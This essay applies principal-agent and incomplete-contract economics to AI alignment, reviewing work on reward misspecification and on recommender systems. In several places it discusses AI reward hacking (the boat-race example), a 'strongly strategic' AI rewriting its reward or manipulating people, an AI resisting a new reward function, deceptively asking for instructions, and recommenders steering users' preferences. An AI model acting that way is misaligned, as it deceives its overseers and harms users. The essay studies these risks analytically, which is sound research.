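*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, is the most thorough attempt to apply the economics to AI. According to a theorem of welfare economics, if people can trade everything they value, nobody has market power, and everyone has the same information, then voluntary trade leads to a result in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a form of alignment". In such a market, people who pursue their own interests end up where a planner maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare would have put them.

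The weights depend on what people own at the start, so someone who owns little gets little weight. A second theorem shows that a society could reach any other such result by first redistributing what people own, but it would still have to choose which result it wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use "misalignment" for the losses that occur when real markets and contracts fall short of this ideal. They call an AI misaligned whenever the reward function guiding its choices differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. This definition covers both a hiring program that discriminates by race and a robot that resists being switched off, so it includes both the structural and the goal-attributing senses of the word.

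Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly compare reward functions to contracts. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but people can't write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They match the reasons contracts have such gaps with reasons designers specify the wrong reward.

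| Why a contract has gaps | Why an AI's reward has gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties didn't foresee something | The designers didn't foresee a side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Design and engineering cost too much |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | No known method can teach the system what is wanted |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the reward |
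| The parties leave disputes to a court | The designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
| Someone hides information for advantage | Designers withhold information from the system, or an advanced system protects its existing reward |

OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors in reward design as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

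The economists' idea of strategic behaviour transfers less easily to AI, because designers don't bargain with machines over rewards. Human agents have their own utility functions, while an AI in principle shares the goal its designer sets. But the written goal may differ from what the designer meant, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest can arise once training has begun under it. They call a system *weakly strategic* if its stated reward differs from people's true aims, and *strongly strategic* if it might rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

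"Weakly strategic" is a generous label for the program in the boat race, which needn't have represented its designers at all. Hadfield-Menell (2021) is more careful in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. He describes incentives as a programming language for behaviour, and says that a system exploiting a bad objective isn't explicitly "trying" to game it, because it has no access to the true goal and so can't detect that the objective differs from it.

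### Selling the firm, and sparing the vase

Economists sometimes recommend selling the business to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate this as giving an AI the true human utility function, or at least information about the wider results of its work. A social network might reward its photo-tagging program for the network's size, advertising revenue and staff retention, as well as for correct tags. When Google's software tagged black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all of these measures.

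The idea of "selling" the firm to an agent is hard to apply to a program. A human owner collects the profit from his business even when it comes from causes that nobody foresaw or described, but a program responds only to what its designers have found a way to measure and feed back to it. The designers therefore still have to work out what to measure, which a real sale makes unnecessary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that Facebook could "sell" itself to its news feed by giving the feed the values that users, advertisers and others care about, "and hence Facebook". This assumes that the company cares about whatever its users care about, which critics of its business model dispute.

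Their other main proposal comes from contract law. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and a vase later appears in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it will ignore the vase and knock it over. A person paid per box will walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and custom supply such unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms.

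Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count those actions as losses. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough. If a robot knocks over a vase while carrying medical equipment that patients urgently need, people may not care about the vase, unless they consider it sacred.

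The implied term works on the human worker because she has something to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that outside penalties such as lost income are hard to apply to an AI, and suggest building in an equivalent of guilt or shame. The designers must then specify the penalty again, though a general penalty for expected disapproval might cover far more cases than a list of fragile objects.

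### The agency model without an employee

Much of the economists' formal model disappears if the agent is a system with no prior interests. Such a system has no effort cost $c$, so the principal needn't pay it to work harder. It has no outside option $\bar u$, so it can't turn the job down, and the participation constraint disappears. It is risk-averse only if someone designs it to be. Its reward is a number in a training program, so the wage $w$ is no longer one of the principal's costs. The principal's remaining task is to choose a measure that is highest when the system does what she wants.

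What survives is Baker's angle between the measure and the aim. Hadfield-Menell, in slides titled *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put Baker's picture next to the AI problem, with the labels "scale" and "alignment". Only the alignment part carries over intact. Baker's agent stops working when more effort would cost him more than the bonus brings in, so his employer can limit the damage from a bad measure by cutting the bonus rate. A machine without effort costs stops only when it runs out of resources. If these limit the length of its action vector to $A$, the action that maximises the measure $g\cdot a$, and its value to the principal, are

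$$a=A\,\frac{g}{|g|},\qquad f\cdot a=A\,|f|\cos\theta$$

The bonus rate doesn't appear. When the employer cut the rate from 1 to 0.4, the salesman whose candour lost him sales did less harm, but multiplying all of a machine's rewards by 0.4 changes nothing. With that sales measure, a machine as active as the employer would ideally want ($A=\sqrt2$) produces a value of 0.63 out of a possible 2. If the cosine is negative, the loss grows with $A$, so a more capable machine does more harm. In a more complex model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which the loss has no limit.

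In practice the size of a reward can affect how a system learns, and designers can add a penalty for large actions, which works like an effort cost. But they can't borrow every remedy that economists use. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example still teaches if his employer drops the bonus for test scores and pays him a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the lesson that designers should sometimes reward a self-driving car less for speed, because they can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. That could work by changing the balance between the two rewards. However, a car trained only on rewards has no equivalent of the salary, so if its designers removed every reward, nothing in its training would favour driving over standing still.

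The rest of the agency problem would return if a system had lasting aims that differed from its principal's and could further them by hiding what it knew or did. The principal would then have to make honesty the better choice for the system, and the system's outside option would be whatever it could gain by evading her.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, more speculatively, what economics might offer in that case. An employer can use education to identify able applicants if education is harder for the less able. Similarly, an AI whose aims are close to its principal's loses less when the principal overrides it, so its willingness to ask for instructions might be a sign of alignment. But a badly aligned AI could choose to ask only when it expected the principal to agree with it. They also warn that designers might have to "buy out" an AI that would otherwise resist a new reward function,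 on terms set by the old function.

The full principal-agent problem can also arise with software that has no aims, because people decide how to use it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg treat these decision-makers as the agents, who may use an algorithm in the public interest or rely on its opacity to hide bias, inefficiency or shirking. Cofone and Strandburg would treat strong disparities between social groups, or lopsided error patterns, as grounds for presuming that the decision-makers should disclose more.

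### LaCroix's three axes

Legal and policy scholars now apply agency theory to AI agents. Kolt (2026) discusses information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation as "evergreen agency problems". Stocker and Lehr write that AI agents appear to fit the framework well "at first glance".

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses agency theory to define the alignment problem itself. By his definition, the problem can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI and either the AI's objective function differs from her true objective or one of them has information the other lacks. He describes cases along three axes: objectives, information and principals.

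Predictive policing illustrates three kinds of misalignment. The first is a failure of objectives. A police force wants less crime, but its software is trained on arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled before. More patrols lead to more arrests, and the software then recommends still more patrols. The second is a failure of information, because the developers, the police and the residents know different things about the data. The third is a conflict over whose aims count, because the residents have the most at stake but the least power to correct the system. LaCroix concludes that asking whether a system is aligned makes sense only if one also asks for whom. He hypothesizes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was an easier case because it had a narrow target and few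 people had a direct stake in it.

LaCroix also argues that in economics conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. They are certainly not sufficient. A car owner who knew everything the repairer knew, and could prove it in court, could pay only for the right repair.

LaCroix's argument that they are not necessary is weaker. He points out that an agent with the same incentives as the principal can inadvertently do something she doesn't want if the two have different information. That is true, but economists don't normally call it an agency problem. Shah lists conflicting incentives as one of the two ingredients of an agency problem, and EBSCO's reference article *Principal–agent problem (agency dilemma)* includes a conflict of interest in its definition.

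Suppose the repairer is the car owner's brother, who wants only what is best for her. He fits a new exhaust because he doesn't know that she plans to scrap the car next week. She could have prevented the waste by telling him, but not by changing how she paid him. Economists treat such cases as team problems. The kinds of asymmetry that LaCroix takes from agency theory also cause harm mainly when interests conflict. It doesn't matter that she can't watch her brother work if he wouldn't shirk, or that a court couldn't verify what he did if she would never sue him. LaCroix can use "agency problem" more widely, but the term would then cover problems with different remedies, since a system that misunderstands its user needs better communication and one that conceals things from her needs incentives or restraints.

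LaCroix accepts one difference between the two fields, which is that people have inherent values while an AI agent has only an objective function that somebody programmed. This claim is about where a system's aims come from, and it doesn't settle whether the system has aims or whether they match the programmed objective. LaCroix discusses such a mismatch, known as the inner alignment problem, but places it on the information axis. A system that had learned to pursue something else would surely differ from its principal in its objectives too. The economists' model doesn't depend on the origin of an agent's wants either, since an employee needs the same incentives whether he got his wants from his parents or from advertising.

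### Agency models as forecasts

Some writers have also used agency theory to judge how dangerous AI is likely to be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, and some come to seek influence for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this was an agency problem with implausibly large *agency rents*, the gains an agent makes because its principal can't monitor it perfectly.

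Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano. He replied that the rents could be quite ordinary, and that the danger would come later if AI systems that had grown rich on them competed with people for resources or influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Agency models estimate what an employee gains by shirking but do not cover what he later does with the money.

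The models are also of little use for understanding accidents in which an AI achieves its goal in a way nobody foresaw, because in nearly all of them the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide and finds a chemical reaction that would kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have ignored the case because its conclusion is so immediate. The lack of catastrophes in economists' models therefore isn't evidence that catastrophes are unlikely.

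After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also warn that small changes to a model's assumptions can overturn its results. They are less worried that AIs don't earn wages, since an AI might value computing power instead. They are also less worried about assuming that somebody can enforce the contract, since people would soon stop using AIs that broke their agreements.

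These replies are too hasty. Computing power can act as a wage only for a system that wants more of it than its task requires, and whether such systems will exist is part of the dispute. Also, people who don't notice that an AI has broken its bargain will keep using it.

Carlier and Davidson still think new models could help estimate the rents that AI systems might gain at their principals' expense. These rents should be higher when tasks are hard to monitor and lower when easily copied systems compete with each other.

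### Misaligned institutions

In some recent AI research, "misaligned" again describes institutions. The economist Anton Korinek separates *direct alignment*, which concerns whether an AI achieves its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, which includes its effects on everyone else. A factory's control system that cuts costs by releasing waste into a river, as the owner intended, would be aligned with the owner but not with the people downstream.

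*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning an AI with its operator can't guarantee good results if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. Its example is the layers of institutions around a recommender system. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, then a count of daily active users in the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. Baker's geometry shows how small errors could accumulate along such a chain. A measure at 37 degrees to the goal can still secure 64% of the possible surplus. But after three steps of 37 degrees in the same direction, revenue would be at 111 degrees to what the user wanted, and pursuing it would work against the user.

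Edelman and colleagues sometimes write that an institution's goals are misaligned and sometimes that its incentives distort people's values. Replacing a company's managers would help if the managers themselves have bad goals, but not if they have decent goals and are held to a bad target.

Edelman and colleagues mainly propose a richer way of representing what people value, so that a system could tell a lasting commitment from a passing impulse or an addiction. This would help if institutions acted badly for lack of information, but Facebook already knew from its surveys which posts users considered bad for the world and still chose the weaker model for demoting them. They also propose new economic mechanisms and more responsive regulation, which could change what a company gains by acting on such information.

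*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less incentive to serve them, even if no AI tried to seize power. The economists' participation constraint helps explain why. A machine without an outside option can't refuse a job, and an employer with enough such machines would no longer need to offer workers anything.

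## What alignment writers mean by a misaligned recommender

Alignment researchers who call a recommender misaligned usually mean that it maximises the wrong metric. Some also blame the company, and a few write as though the software had aims, but most proposed fixes change what the system measures and rewards.

### The metric, the recommendations or the system

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon urged people who want to do the most useful work they can to work on aligning recommenders. They complain that Facebook, YouTube and others maximise clicks, time spent and daily users, which are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". In their view, a better recommender would serve what a user would want if she had more information and more time to think. It might send her a monthly summary of how she split her time between politics, sport and education,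 and let her set the split she would prefer. They also suggest using regulation, press criticism and the choices of users and employees to give companies a reason to adopt better metrics.

Vendrov and Nixon think companies would profit from aligned recommenders, although that last suggestion sounds like a complaint about how companies earn their money. They consider three reasons why nobody has built them yet. Such recommenders might not be worth much money, they might be very hard to build, or the solution might be a public good, which companies have too little reason to pay for because others would share the benefit. They choose the last two, though critics of advertising would probably choose the first. They expect companies to invest heavily once somebody shows that the idea works, but concede that a company able to reduce anger in a feed could also increase it.

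Their main argument, however, concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. They guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem of aligning such AI, since both require better ways of learning what people want. But the meaning of "unaligned" shifts between the two cases. Their "unaligned" recommenders have poor metrics, whereas much of the worry about general AI concerns systems that pursue aims of their own. A commenter raised roughly this objection, arguing that the core of AI alignment is that a system acts deliberately and plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. A co-author of the essay replied that a small but growing share of recommenders learn by trial and error and can carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective. The commenter thought most such programs were better described as repeating what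 had worked before.

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) comes closest to attributing an aim to the recommender. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes algorithms that learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. A person still chose clicks as the objective, so part of his complaint is about a metric. He also makes a claim about the means, since nobody programmed the software to change anyone's preferences. His remedy for AI in general is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them.

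*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea of a principal from agency theory. It defines value alignment as making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of the principal "on whose behalf it acts". Recommenders have several principals under this definition, since recommendations should fit the goals of "users, system designers, and society as a whole". These groups often disagree, so the definition needs a way to settle disputes. In one project the paper describes, volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff at a food-delivery charity each helped to build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries.

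Their example of "recommender misalignment" is clickbait, such as the lurid thumbnails that led YouTube to replace clicks with watch time. Other companies measured how long a reader stayed on the page, or how many of the people who clicked also shared the post. Later they trained models on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. All these changes are to the measure, and they would make sense even if the recommender had no desire for clicks. Stray and colleagues warn that fixing one problem can create another. Rewarding time in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They instead propose involving the people affected from the start, letting users teach the system their values directly, developing standard measures of well-being, and asking people to judge a month's recommendations in retrospect, none of which would change how the company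 earns its money.

In their 2022 paper, Stray and colleagues treat alignment as one of several vocabularies for talking about values, alongside fairness, integrity and well-being. They point out that telling a company not to maximise engagement leaves open what it should maximise instead. Giving users what they ask for isn't always a safe alternative. Suppose a recommender can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and she asks for dieting videos that are likely to make it worse. The recommender should show her the videos if the standard is her wishes, but perhaps not if it is her welfare.

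Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, repeats the 2021 definition almost word for word, but varies what he describes as aligned or misaligned. He first calls the metrics "imperfectly aligned" with users' interests, then sets out to align the recommendations, and later writes of "misaligned recommenders". His simulation shows that he mainly means the reward. Simulated people either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and tend to copy neighbours who do well. Someone whose neighbour cheats can ask a recommender for a new neighbour. Carvalho trains an "aligned" recommender by rewarding it for the final number of cooperators, and an "engagement maximizer" by rewarding it for the number of requests it receives. People with cooperative neighbours don't ask for new ones, so a recommender can raise its engagement by introducing people to cheats.

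Fewer people generally cooperated under the engagement maximisers than under the aligned recommenders, although in a population of 30, about half still cooperated under the best engagement maximiser. Carvalho proposes competition as a remedy, with people able to copy the recommender of a more successful neighbour. When an aligned recommender started with a tenth of the users and an engagement maximiser with the rest, the aligned one ended with just over half. About 47% of people then cooperated, compared with 6% when the engagement maximiser had no rival.

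This is weak evidence for competition. Carvalho couldn't train recommenders directly on a population of 1,000, so he used simple rules instead, and the "engagement maximizer" in this contest recommended people at random. A company that is good at raising engagement might do better. Carvalho also suspects that a recommender trained under competition could serve users well until it dominated the market and then exploit them. The system would have learned that strategy itself, so his complaint would no longer be only about the reward.

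### A feed that gets better, then worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the most exact account of what a bad metric can do. Their example is a feed whose designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue ($s_A$), the quality of engagement ($s_B$), the diversity of content ($s_C$) and the well-being of the community ($s_D$). Overall utility is their sum,

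$$U=s_A+s_B+s_C+s_D$$

and because users have limited attention and screens have limited space, the squares of the four can total at most 100:

$$s_A^2+s_B^2+s_C^2+s_D^2\le 100$$

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designer tells the system to raise revenue and engagement quality, and leaves out diversity and well-being.

Suppose a chronological feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, which are measured, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which are not. The system then raises revenue and engagement quality in step with each other, while diversity and well-being fall in step with each other.

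| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Measured total | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric works well at first, because the feed can gain a lot of revenue and engagement quality by giving up a little diversity and well-being. Beyond the midpoint, it does harm. The last step in the table raises the measured total by only 0.14 and lowers diversity and well-being by 2 units. Baker's angle between the measure and the aim stays at 45 degrees, but each further unit of the measured total requires giving up more diversity and well-being.

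Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing an incomplete metric can cause unlimited losses. They assume that utility rises with every attribute, that raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, that the metric rises with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, and that the system pushes the metric as high as it can go. The crucial condition is that, for every value of $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to the human is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under these conditions, the system will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete metric that a system could push to its limit while utility kept returning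 to an acceptable level.

As written, the feed doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Because the values are squared, a negative value uses up attention just as a positive one does. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, and utility stops falling at 14.1. The loss could be unlimited only if pushing them lower kept freeing resources. Suppose each unit below zero added one unit to the 100 available. If diversity and well-being both fell to −50, revenue and engagement quality could rise to 10 each, and overall utility would be −80.

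One of their repairs is to keep changing the metric. At each point, the designer works out how much utility each attribute adds per unit of the resource it uses. At the start, this ratio is 1/2 each for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 each for diversity and well-being, so the designer had chosen the right pair to measure. When all four attributes reach 5, the ratio is 1/10 for each, and she should stop. This works only if she can see all four attributes often enough and the system doesn't waste resources.

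Another repair forbids the system from changing anything the metric omits. In the example this would achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already split in the best way between revenue and engagement quality. Combining the two repairs works better. The designer could first let the system trade diversity against revenue while holding the others fixed, which would move them from 7 and 1 to 5 each. She could then do the same with well-being and engagement quality, reaching the best possible total of 20.

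Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the designer and the system as a principal and an agent with different objectives, but their proof doesn't depend on what the system wants. They treat the system as "a black box" and need only something that pushes the metric to its limit. Because the result depends on what the metric leaves out, a team of engineers who tested thousands of small changes and kept those that raised the metric would cause the same loss.

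The model also assumes that the principal is a designer who values a unit of community well-being exactly as much as a unit of advertising revenue. A company that cared only about revenue would find nothing wrong with a metric that tracked only revenue, though its users might.

### When the platform means well

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that many people seem to regret the time they spend online. They mention misaligned incentives as one possible explanation, but argue that "the problem runs deeper". In their model, the platform has no interest in profit and tries only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they keep consuming. Like Cooper and Arnao, they compare the platform to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps, but their host is trying to please the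 guest.

They divide the user into two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". With probability $p$, an item in the feed appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and after each item the chance that it still wants more is $q$. The time an item takes up would be worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, her expected benefit and the expected number of items she sees are

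$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first fraction in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the second covers the time she keeps scrolling after she would rather have left. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. The following figures are invented, with $W=1$ and $\bar v=1.5$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Expected items seen | Expected benefit |
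|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that counts items would score the last two feeds the same, though one is worth seven times as much to the user. If the platform keeps making the original feed more moreish, the count rises to 15, where her benefit is zero. Any further increase would make opening the app leave her worse off, so she quits and the count drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and it might explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

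They conclude that making a feed more moreish can benefit the user, up to a point, if content that tempts system 1 also tends to be more enjoyable for system 2. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has. It could find out by collecting some information besides behaviour, and then decide where features such as autoplay or enforced breaks make sense.

This claim is about the metric, and it would hold even if the company's source of income played no part in the problem. An independent browser plug-in that reordered the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it knew only how long she stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that profit may be a large part of the problem on real platforms, but argue that regulators would still need a model of how users behave. In their model, one part of the user can want the next video while another wants to go to bed, so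 naming the user as principal may not be specific enough. They side with system 2, the part that wants to go to bed, which is plausible but is a moral judgment that behavioural data cannot supply.

### Choosing the weights

Even if behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people value, a platform has to decide how much weight to give each kind of behaviour. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study this choice with tools from economics. They cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on contracts only in passing and say their model most resembles Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's theory of tournaments, in which workers compete for prizes that depend on their rank. In their model, two producers compete for the top place in a user's feed. The producers are the agents, and the weights on predicted clicks, likes and shares serve as a contract.

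Milli and colleagues judge each kind of behaviour by three properties. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the user is to behave in that way towards the item she values more. *Noise* is the error in the platform's predictions of the behaviour. *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for a producer to induce the behaviour without improving the item, for instance with a misleading title. For the user, the best weight on behaviour $j$ is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the noise:

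$$w_j\;\propto\;\frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, while a click has a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The like is three times as informative about what the user values, but the formula gives the click the larger weight, in a ratio of 10 to 7.5. With these weights, the better item ranks first about 90% of the time. Weighting the behaviours by value-faithfulness alone would reduce this to 88%, and using only likes would reduce it to 86%. Noise lowers a behaviour's weight here because it puts items in the wrong order, whereas in contract theory it lowers the best bonus because the agent dislikes risk.

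The formula doesn't include how hard a behaviour is to fake. Both producers find it equally worthwhile to manipulate the user's responses, so in equilibrium they put in the same effort and the user sees the same ranking as if neither had tried. Because this effort is wasted, the producers would prefer weights on behaviours that are hard to fake. When noise makes the ranking almost random, or is so low that the better item is sure to win, they have little reason to manipulate it. They waste more effort at noise levels in between.

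This result assumes that producers can chase clicks without making the item itself any better or worse. That assumption removes the main danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a teacher drills pupils for the test at the expense of everything else. Real publishers may change what they produce. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli and colleagues quote, European political parties felt that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative and led them towards more extreme policies.

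Milli and colleagues also tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They ranked only pages with at least 100,000 views in a month. Facebook had given each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, while the formula put most of the weight on "love" and "wow". Ranking pages from 2017 with the formula's weights produced more value for users, less misinformation and more reputable sources than Facebook's weights did.

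The gain in user value is the least persuasive of these findings. Milli and colleagues assumed that a "love" reaction shows that a user valued the page, and weighted the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. The findings on misinformation and sources are stronger, because they rest on the judgments of fact-checkers and other experts. But nobody saw the reordered pages, so the test couldn't show how users or publishers would have responded.

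### What users say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them directly whether the feed gave them what they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet affected their view of each political side.

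The table shows the average difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers for the chronological feed varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
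| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed was clearly angrier and more partisan, but the evidence that it failed its users is more mixed. Users liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, but liked its tweets overall slightly more. It made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences, a conclusion that fits the political tweets much better than the rest. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so for political tweets, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

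The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows only angry accounts, an angry feed may be what she asked for. The audit found more anger than the participants' choice of accounts would explain. The audit has limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated about twenty tweets each, one at a time, which isn't how people normally read a feed. They may also have claimed to have more high-minded tastes than they do. The audit captured a single moment, so it could miss slow effects, such as authors learning to write angrier tweets.

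Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's feed by what that person said they wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed can therefore fit its users' stated preferences better and still be bad for public debate, which is a problem for any definition of alignment that includes both users and society. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by ranking the less hostile ones higher, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side.

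*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the audit's data, also describes an earlier trial by Twitter staff and outside academics. The trial covered about two million users, some of whom received a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

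Experiments on lasting attitudes have produced several null results. Milli and colleagues report that a large 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how hostile users felt towards the other political side, up to three months after the study began. That study couldn't detect effects that work through publishers, because changing the feed for only some users leaves publishers' incentives nearly the same.

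Two more recent field experiments on X complicate the picture. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser tool to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing them more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes moved their feelings towards the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment varied only one kind of content, so it shows that such posts affect those feelings but doesn't show that ranking by engagement has the same effect overall.

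Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change, perhaps because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties. If the algorithm has already shaped whom people follow, an experiment that only turns it off may miss part of its influence.

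These experiments mostly measure harm to politics rather than whether a feed gives its users what they want. Vendrov and Nixon's essay had treated the two as one problem. It originally blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. The commenter who had questioned whether recommenders act deliberately also checked the sources for these claims and found them weak. He was unsure whether recommenders were a major problem. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't depend on it.

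The audit came later and partly answers him, since it found a measurable gap between the political tweets Twitter chose and those its users said they wanted. It doesn't resolve his doubts about the fixes. He worried that a system trained on people's retrospective judgments might go badly wrong on content unlike anything they had judged. He also worried that people might, on reflection, reject everything that was merely fun, and then stop using the app because it had become dull.

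## Steering that no party's incentives explain

A recommender trained on people's considered judgments could also raise its score by changing the people who judge. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that this can happen whenever a system learns from human feedback, because making people easier to satisfy is one way to get better feedback. A company may profit from this, but the profit doesn't explain the method if nobody there chose it or knew about it.

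Suppose a feed shows a left-wing reader ten posts (the numbers here are invented). She clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so ten left-wing posts get 4 clicks on average. But three right-wing posts would annoy her so much that she would then click on 70% of left-wing posts. Three right-wing posts followed by seven left-wing ones would therefore get an average of 0.3 + 4.9 = 5.2 clicks. A program that picks each post for its chance of an immediate click will never show her the right-wing posts. A program that maximises clicks over the whole visit will show them if the visit lasts more than six posts, since at six both plans average 2.4 clicks.

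### Changing the users instead of the predictions

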